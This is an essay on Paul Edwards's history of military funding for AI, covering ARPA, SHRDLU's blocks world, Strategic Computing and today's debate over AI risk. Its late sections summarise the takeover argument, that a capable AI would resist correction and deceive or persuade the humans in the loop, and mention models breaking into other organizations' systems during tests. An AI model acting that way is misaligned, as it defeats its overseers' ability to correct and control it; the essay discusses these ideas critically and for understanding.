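Edwards argues that researchers and military sponsors shape one another's aims, a process he calls mutual orientation. He rejects the view that military support was "benign or disinterested", but he also denies that generals told scientists what to think. "More often than not, it was civilians, not military planners", he writes, who pushed computers into military uses. His main example is Forrester's search for a sponsor for Whirlwind.

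The process works through ordinary paperwork. Researchers who need money have to explain what their work is good for, so they learn what the sponsor worries about. The sponsor learns from their proposals what computers might do, and starts to want it. After some years both sides favor problems that each can describe in its own terms. Agre names planning, vision, learning and problem solving as such problems. To a graduate student, "planning" was an abstract puzzle about sequences of actions, but an ARPA official could use the same word to explain the work's value to the Pentagon.

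The robot Shakey, which researchers at the Stanford Research Institute built with ARPA money from 1966, shows how much the two descriptions could differ. The project was titled "Application of Intelligent Automata to Reconnaissance", but the robot spent its time pushing large blocks around a few tidy rooms.

Mutual orientation is a plausible account of how grants work, but it is hard to refute because it fits whether researchers take up a military problem (they oriented themselves to the sponsor) or an abstract one (the sponsor oriented itself to them). To test it, a historian needs cases in which the sponsor was different or changed its terms.

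### Microworlds

Edwards sees the clearest link between AI and closed-world politics in the microworld, a small, fully specified domain in which a program works. The best-known example is SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT between 1968 and 1970. It simulated a table with colored blocks, pyramids and a box, and a user could type English instructions for a simulated arm to carry out.

Suppose the arm is holding a block, and the user tells the program to find a taller one and put it into the box. The program works out the grammar of the sentence and searches its list of objects for a block taller than the one in the hand. It decides that "it" means the taller block rather than the held one. The hand must be empty and the taller block must have nothing on it before the arm can pick it up, so the program first puts down the held block and moves away anything in the way. Then it looks for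 a free space in the box. If the user later asks why it moved a small pyramid, the program can name the goal that the move served.

Nobody had seen a program connect grammar, reference and action so well. But SHRDLU's world contained only the objects on its list. Blocks had no weight and never slipped, the arm never missed, and nothing moved unless the program moved it. The philosopher John Haugeland imagined a user offering to trade SHRDLU a squirt gun for one of its blocks. Adding a definition of "trade" wouldn't have helped much, because nothing on the table belonged to anyone and the program had no desires. To understand the offer, it would have needed much of what people know about property, toys and fair exchange, and nothing in Winograd's methods suggested how to supply that knowledge.

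For Edwards, such programs resemble the rooms from which officers ran the Cold War. He writes that the closed world of simulations and electronic battlefields is "the form of politics and war for brains seen as computers". An important difference is that the Air Force assumed the dots on its map of the Ho Chi Minh Trail were trucks, while Minsky and Papert (1970) told their sponsor in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* that a microworld was a "fairyland" and that most statements true of it would be false of the real world.

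Researchers also had good reasons of their own to work this way. The JOHNNIAC had a fast memory of about 20 kilobytes, and no computer of the 1960s could have stored a useful share of what a child knows. Simplification is also normal in science, and physicists made much progress by ignoring friction. The MIT laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* defended the blocks world as better suited to studying language and common sense than the puzzles, games and theorems of earlier AI.

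Britain offers a comparison, since civilian research councils paid for most AI there. At Edinburgh, Donald Michie's group built a robot called Freddy, which by 1973 could assemble a toy car from parts heaped on a table. The group was working in a microworld without ARPA's money. The comparison is imperfect, because Michie had been a wartime codebreaker and his group followed American work closely. Still, it suggests that small computers and scientific habit explain the form of the microworld better than military demand does. ARPA's money probably explains how long researchers could work on microworlds before anyone asked them for something useful.

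### The free hand and the Mansfield Amendment

Many who worked in the ARPA laboratories would say that the money had little effect on their ideas, because they chose their own problems. Skinner considers the "free rein" that ARPA gave researchers essential to AI's success in the 1960s. Agre likewise recalls that AI laboratories ran for more than twenty years with very little detailed supervision. His first five years as a graduate student were paid for by a foundation that existed to support military research but knowingly gave fellowships to opponents of militarism. He spent many months on that fellowship, and later on ARPA funding, reading phenomenology and literary theory, and became a critic of AI.

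According to Rosenzweig, Licklider told another official that ARPA should fund only research with "a good prospect of solving problems" that interested the Defense Department. But he and his successors judged military relevance loosely. Congress made that harder in late 1969 with the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the department from paying for research without "a direct and apparent relationship" to a specific military function. Congress softened the wording within a year, but ARPA's managers had already begun to ask for practical applications.

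The new terms changed what researchers did. In 1971 ARPA started a five-year program on speech understanding with a fixed target: a system that could follow connected speech using a vocabulary of 1,000 words. George Heilmeier, who became director in 1975, wanted programs for jobs such as reading hand-sent Morse code. Garvey quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who remembered ARPA cutting contracts of $2 million a year "to almost nothing". The new terms affected the field's direction as well as its size, which suggests that sponsors influenced the choice of problems and that researchers' earlier freedom had depended on a policy ARPA could withdraw.

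This evidence has limits. Moravec blamed the cuts on researchers who had promised too much, so Congress wasn't the only cause. Newell led the study group that proposed the speech target, so the program was another case of mutual orientation rather than an order from above. Expert systems, which apply rules taken from a human specialist, were the most practical new idea of the 1970s, but they grew out of a chemistry program that Edward Feigenbaum and his colleagues had begun at Stanford in 1965, before the amendment.

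The sociologist James Fleck took a different view of influence in "Development and Establishment in Artificial Intelligence" (1982), describing AI as a field with an establishment, a small group of founders who controlled the computers, the money and the training of students. ARPA's way of giving grants helped create this establishment. Licklider deliberately divided his budget among a handful of institutions. In 1961 he had already urged the Air Force to support AI because "intelligent and dedicated young research workers" were ready to work on it. Kita thinks he meant Minsky, McCarthy and others who had worked with him. Agre adds that the main laboratories shared results in internal reports and over ARPA's own network, and often didn't teach students to write for journals. Outsiders would have found it hard to follow the discussion.

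Fleck's account reconciles most of the evidence. ARPA chose researchers and let them choose their own problems, so they both felt free and were free. But ARPA's choice of people gave one approach the best machines and most of the students for a decade or more. Researchers with other ideas, including those working on neural networks, had fewer resources. Funding can shape a field in this way without changing any of the arguments inside a favored laboratory. Agre thinks it is unfair to say that AI's founders adapted their work to suit military funders, and equally wrong to call the field independent. In his view, the founders didn't have to adapt because they and their sponsors already saw the world as a large technical system with people among its components.

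### Strategic Computing

Chapter 9 of *The Closed World* covers the 1980s, when the Pentagon was much more explicit about what it wanted. In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year "Fifth Generation" project, worth about $500 million, to build new computers and AI software. Feigenbaum gave a keynote speech at the announcement and praised the plan. According to Garvey, Feigenbaum then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn of the threat. In 1983 he and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued in a book that an American response was essential to national defense.

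That autumn ARPA, by then called DARPA, announced the Strategic Computing Initiative, with a plan to spend $600 million in its first five years. It promised the Army a driverless vehicle, the Air Force an electronic copilot and the Navy a battle-management system. In *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman (2002) describe a disagreement within the agency about these promises. Robert Kahn, who conceived the program, wanted to build up computing in general and let applications follow. The director, Robert Cooper, wanted applications he could sell to Congress. Cooper won, though many of the researchers the program funded shared Kahn's aims.

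Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, founded in 1984, opposed parts of both Strategic Computing and the space-based missile defense that President Reagan had proposed the year before. In its plan for Strategic Computing, DARPA itself expected missile defense to depend almost completely on automated systems, because people could not react fast enough. Critics replied that nobody could test such software under the conditions of a nuclear war. Recent news of a long series of computer failures in the American early-warning system supported their case. In Edwards's account, the two superpowers' nuclear forces had become "a single, tightly coupled system". Each side's sensors detected the other's moves almost at once and prompted a response, so a few errors could raise alert levels very fast.

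Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist, made a different complaint in his review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book. He observed that Simon and Newell had, a quarter of a century earlier, described Japan's goals as nearly achieved. The driverless vehicle's performance partly supported his complaint. In a 1985 demonstration it covered about a kilometer of road at roughly walking pace, and shadows on the pavement could confuse its vision system. The Army lost interest before the end of the decade. By 1993 DARPA had spent about $1 billion on the program, which paid for useful advances in parallel computers and speech recognition but produced nothing like the general machine intelligence its planners had described.

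## What the history implies for claims about AI today

In May 2026 Edwards gave a lecture in Turin on whether *The Closed World* still applies to military AI. In the abstract, published by the Politecnico di Torino (2026), he wrote that the Pentagon's big AI program of the 1980s "fizzled" but also "set directions for systems now in use". In *Cyberpunks in Cyberspace*, he called theories and fictions about the mind "political constructs" and hoped the military past of computing would serve as "a cautionary tale". In a passage of *The Closed World* that Talbott quotes, he judged the automatic control that SAGE promised "largely an illusion". Events that the designers had left out kept getting in, so the closed world was "a leaky container, constantly patched and repatched".

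These claims are about how people came to hold certain ideas and what happened when they relied on certain machines. Edwards does not infer from them that brains don't compute or that AI must fail. Readers who want to draw those conclusions need further arguments.

### What a military origin proves

Even if the idea of the mind as an information processor came out of weapons research, that would not make it false. Rejecting the idea because of its origin is the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief by how people came to hold it instead of by the reasons for it. For example, Miller found that listeners misheard more words when the list of possible words was longer, and psychologists can repeat that test whatever their views on war.

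The idea's origins do matter when someone cites its popularity as evidence for it. Agreement among psychologists in 1965 would support the idea if most of them had compared the alternatives and preferred this one. It would be weaker support if many had adopted the idea because the best-funded laboratories already used it, though the experimental evidence would be unaffected. In that case, psychologists would also have neglected some rival models without refuting them.

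One neglected rival, the neural network, later did very well. It is a set of layered computing elements that adjust their states in response to one another. In the 1970s the psychologists James McClelland and David Rumelhart doubted the view, held by Chomsky and others, that the mind handles language by applying clear rules to symbols. According to Stanford Report's *The cognitive research behind AI’s rise* (2024), McClelland was thinking of experiments on single cells in a cat's cortex, whose responses to line segments were continuous and depended on context. Rumelhart had proposed in 1977 that readers use all the available information at once to identify a letter or word. Together they built a neural network to model how people perceive letters and words.

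In 1986 Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed the power of backpropagation, a method of training such networks. The network gives an answer, and the method calculates how the error would change if each connection were slightly stronger or weaker. It then adjusts every connection a little to reduce the error. After many rounds the network gives better answers, although nobody has written rules for it. McClelland says virtually all the AI systems behind today's technology industry depend on this method.

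Slow computers and ARPA's preference for symbolic AI help explain why neural networks took so long to succeed. But their success offers little support for the hope that a neglected rival would free psychology from the computer. McClelland and Rumelhart also treated perception as computation, though of a different kind, and McClelland now draws on deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, for ideas about the human mind. Turing's prediction about how people would come to speak of machines still holds, although the machines now work in a completely different way.

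### From small worlds to open ones

SHRDLU could handle a table of blocks, but its design did not show how to handle anything else. A skeptic might expect today's AI to fail in the same way outside the tasks it was trained on. That worry is more reasonable for open-ended tasks than for verifiable ones, where someone can reliably check the answer, such as by running tests on a computer program. Developers can let a model attempt a verifiable task thousands of times and reward the attempts that pass. They have no comparable check for good advice, which is a reason to expect slower progress on open-ended tasks, but not a reason to expect no progress.

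Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to test AI on less tidy work. They gave AI agents (programs that carry out many steps on their own) real freelance projects. The score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent.

That score is more than a year old, so it is a poor guide to whether current agents still have SHRDLU's weakness, and it doesn't show the limits of later ones. Even a high score wouldn't show that AI had overcome the weakness, because a freelance project is more enclosed than many jobs. The client has said what is wanted, and the work ends on delivery.

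The comparison with SHRDLU is also weak because Winograd had to build SHRDLU's knowledge of its world into the program, while a modern network learns much of what it uses from huge amounts of text. A current chatbot can explain why a child might trade a block for Haugeland's squirt gun.

Edwards's leaky container is a better guide than the microworld because it applies to any system that people trust too much, whatever its method. A company may judge its AI by the work that can be counted and assume the rest is going equally well, as the officers who ran Igloo White did.

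### Who pays for AI now

AI began as a subsidized public project, but the AI scholar Kate Crawford, quoted in boundary 2 online, says it has been "relentlessly privatized". Private capital now pays for most work on the most capable models, which changes the Pentagon's position. In the 1970s ARPA could redirect the field by changing the terms of a few contracts, whereas today, as Edwards notes in the Politecnico di Torino abstract, private firms market AI tools to American and NATO forces. A firm with other customers can also refuse the Pentagon's terms. *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a public conflict between the Pentagon and Anthropic over limits on autonomous weapons. The MIT laboratory of 1970 would have had little bargaining power in such a dispute.

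Mutual orientation may continue between AI companies and their customers. Companies learn what customers will pay for, and their products shape what customers want. Fleck's picture of AI as a field with an establishment may fit even better now than it did in 1982, since few organizations can afford to train the largest models. But commercial investors judge a product by whether it sells, a test Licklider never applied. A historian of AI today would therefore look for neglected ideas among those with no obvious market.

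The history of neural networks complicates any simple contrast between military and private money. The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, and the Office of Naval Research funded McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton in the late 1970s and early 1980s, so today's commercial technology also has some military funding behind it. That is weak evidence that the military influenced its content. McClelland's objections to symbolic rules came from physiology, and he told Stanford Report that he "was never thinking about building an AI". A historian making the kind of case Edwards made about Miller would have to find out what Navy officials wanted from the work and whether the researchers adjusted to it. On the present evidence, federal money helped an unfashionable idea survive, nearly the reverse of what ARPA's money did for symbolic AI.

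### Edwards and the extinction course

Research on the dangers of AI has sponsors too, and Edwards has received some of their money. In the summer of 2017 Stephen Luby, an epidemiologist at Stanford, asked him to help teach a first-year course on human extinction. According to The Stanford Daily's *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction* (2020), they first taught it in spring 2019. They had expected 40 students and got almost 100.

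The course Edwards taught with Luby covered nuclear war, pandemics, environmental collapse and AI. According to their syllabus, *Preventing Human Extinction* (Edwards and Luby, 2020), Edwards lectured on the environment and on nuclear war, for which students read a timeline of close calls. Luby gave both lectures on AI, including one on how to shape a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Stanford Report's *Stanford course on human extinction and cognitive biases strikes a chord* describes the AI threat as "malevolent uses" of the technology, while the student newspaper described it as misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Edwards has taken malevolent uses much more seriously than misalignment.

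The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative grew out of the course and began with about 20 undergraduates. Some came from the university's effective altruism group, part of a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. The foundation Open Philanthropy gave Luby and Edwards more than $1.5 million to launch the initiative, according to a July 2023 *Washington Post* story. Open Philanthropy describes one $250,000 grant to Stanford as support for the pair's work with students, including research and a speaker series.

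Edwards told the *Post* that he had expected students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, problems he called "ultraserious". Some were more concerned that AI would become as intelligent as people and destroy them. Edwards considered climate change a bigger threat. He also disliked the way writers on AI safety worked. They posted on online forums and revised in response to comments, which made their prose readable but bypassed expert review. He called the result an "alternate universe" that cut out the academic world. Asked whether AI could take over all the computers it would need to end humanity, he answered, "Not happening". He said there were "too many humans in the loop" and would be for 20 or 30 years. But the rapid release of new models had convinced him that there should be room to think about AI safety.

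The grants evidently did not buy his agreement. Fleck's account of ARPA also fits here, since a sponsor can choose whom to support and then let them say what they like. The money probably had more effect on students. By 2023 Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on training and recruiting people to work against rogue AI, and it offered student leaders up to $80,000 a year. The founder of one Stanford group planned to recruit students and avoid "unaligned AI professors".

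### Humans in the loop

Edwards forecast that people would stay in the loop until at least 2043, and argued that AI could not take over while they did. Later evidence bears mostly on the forecast. The research group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's mostly software tasks, the horizon had reached about an hour by March 2025. Several companies also disclosed in 2026 that their models had entered other organizations' real systems during tests.

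A programmer who gives an AI an hour's work doesn't approve each step. If "in the loop" means that a person checks every action, people are already leaving it, far sooner than Edwards expected. A takeover would require much more, because the AI would have to keep control of its computers against the people who own the buildings, supply the electricity and repair the machines. Neither completing a long task nor breaking into a company's network shows that a model could do this. Edwards may still be right that no takeover is coming, but the reason he gave is weaker than it was in 2023.

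His own history also shows that a human in the loop can do little to prevent mistakes. During some of the Cold War's false alarms, people stepped in correctly and may have prevented a nuclear war. But the people in the control room in Thailand attacked decoys because they saw only what was on the screen. A supervisor needs time and an independent source of information. In the Turin abstract, Edwards lists "ever-shrinking decision times" among the pressures behind military AI. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses fully autonomous weapons that are already in testing.

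In *We Have Been Assimilated*, Edwards (2018) had earlier described a way to lose control without any takeover. He compared algorithmic systems to the Borg, the *Star Trek* collective that absorbs everyone it meets. He argued that these systems are complex, opaque and alien, that they become infrastructure on which everyone depends, and that people have joined them "all too willingly".

People who take the possibility of an AI takeover seriously argue that a system able to plan would have a reason to resist correction, because it would pursue almost any goal more successfully with more resources and would fail if someone switched it off. They don't assume that the AI would be conscious or hate anyone. They also argue that developers have no reliable way to give it exactly the goals they intend. On this view, a capable system would treat the people in the loop as an obstacle and try to deceive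 or persuade them. *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025) discusses a strong version of the claim, Nate Soares's view that superintelligent AI could kill everyone within our lifetimes and that countries should band together to stop it. *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026) reports a warning about superintelligence from Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic that September. Longer time horizons make the planning in this argument easier to believe than it was in 2023, but they are much weaker evidence about what a system would want.

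Timnit Gebru, who formerly co-led Google's work on ethical AI, told the *Post* that "the conversation is just hijacked". She and other critics say that talk of rogue AI draws attention away from harms that people already suffer, such as racist algorithms that help decide who gets a mortgage and companies' use of artists' work without payment. Open Philanthropy's spokesman replied that these harms deserve a robust response, but that they and the larger risk both arise because AI systems do not behave as their programmers intended. That explanation fits biased mortgage algorithms better than the unpaid use of artists' work, which is usually deliberate. Gebru's objection is about priorities, so it could be correct even if the risk of extinction were real.

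Other critics reject the extinction forecast itself. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, separates AI safety from AI doom, a distinction that would also suit Edwards. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story imposed by the AI industry. But the story is older than the present industry. In his 1995 essay, Edwards discussed *The Terminator* (1984), in which a military computer starts a nuclear war, and linked it to the early-warning failures and plans for autonomous weapons of those years. In any case, a forecast that begins in a film or a company's publicity may still be correct, and rejecting it because of its origin would be the genetic fallacy, just as it would be for a theory of the mind.

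The Cold War debate over missile defense offers a close parallel. Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, discusses the historian Benjamin Wilson's account of the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, who publicly criticized missile defense while holding contracts with weapons makers. The contracts are a good reason to check their argument carefully, but they don't settle whether the missiles would have worked. Matias thinks any dispute among experts about AI is also a fight over money and influence, and he applies this to his own call for independent evaluation.
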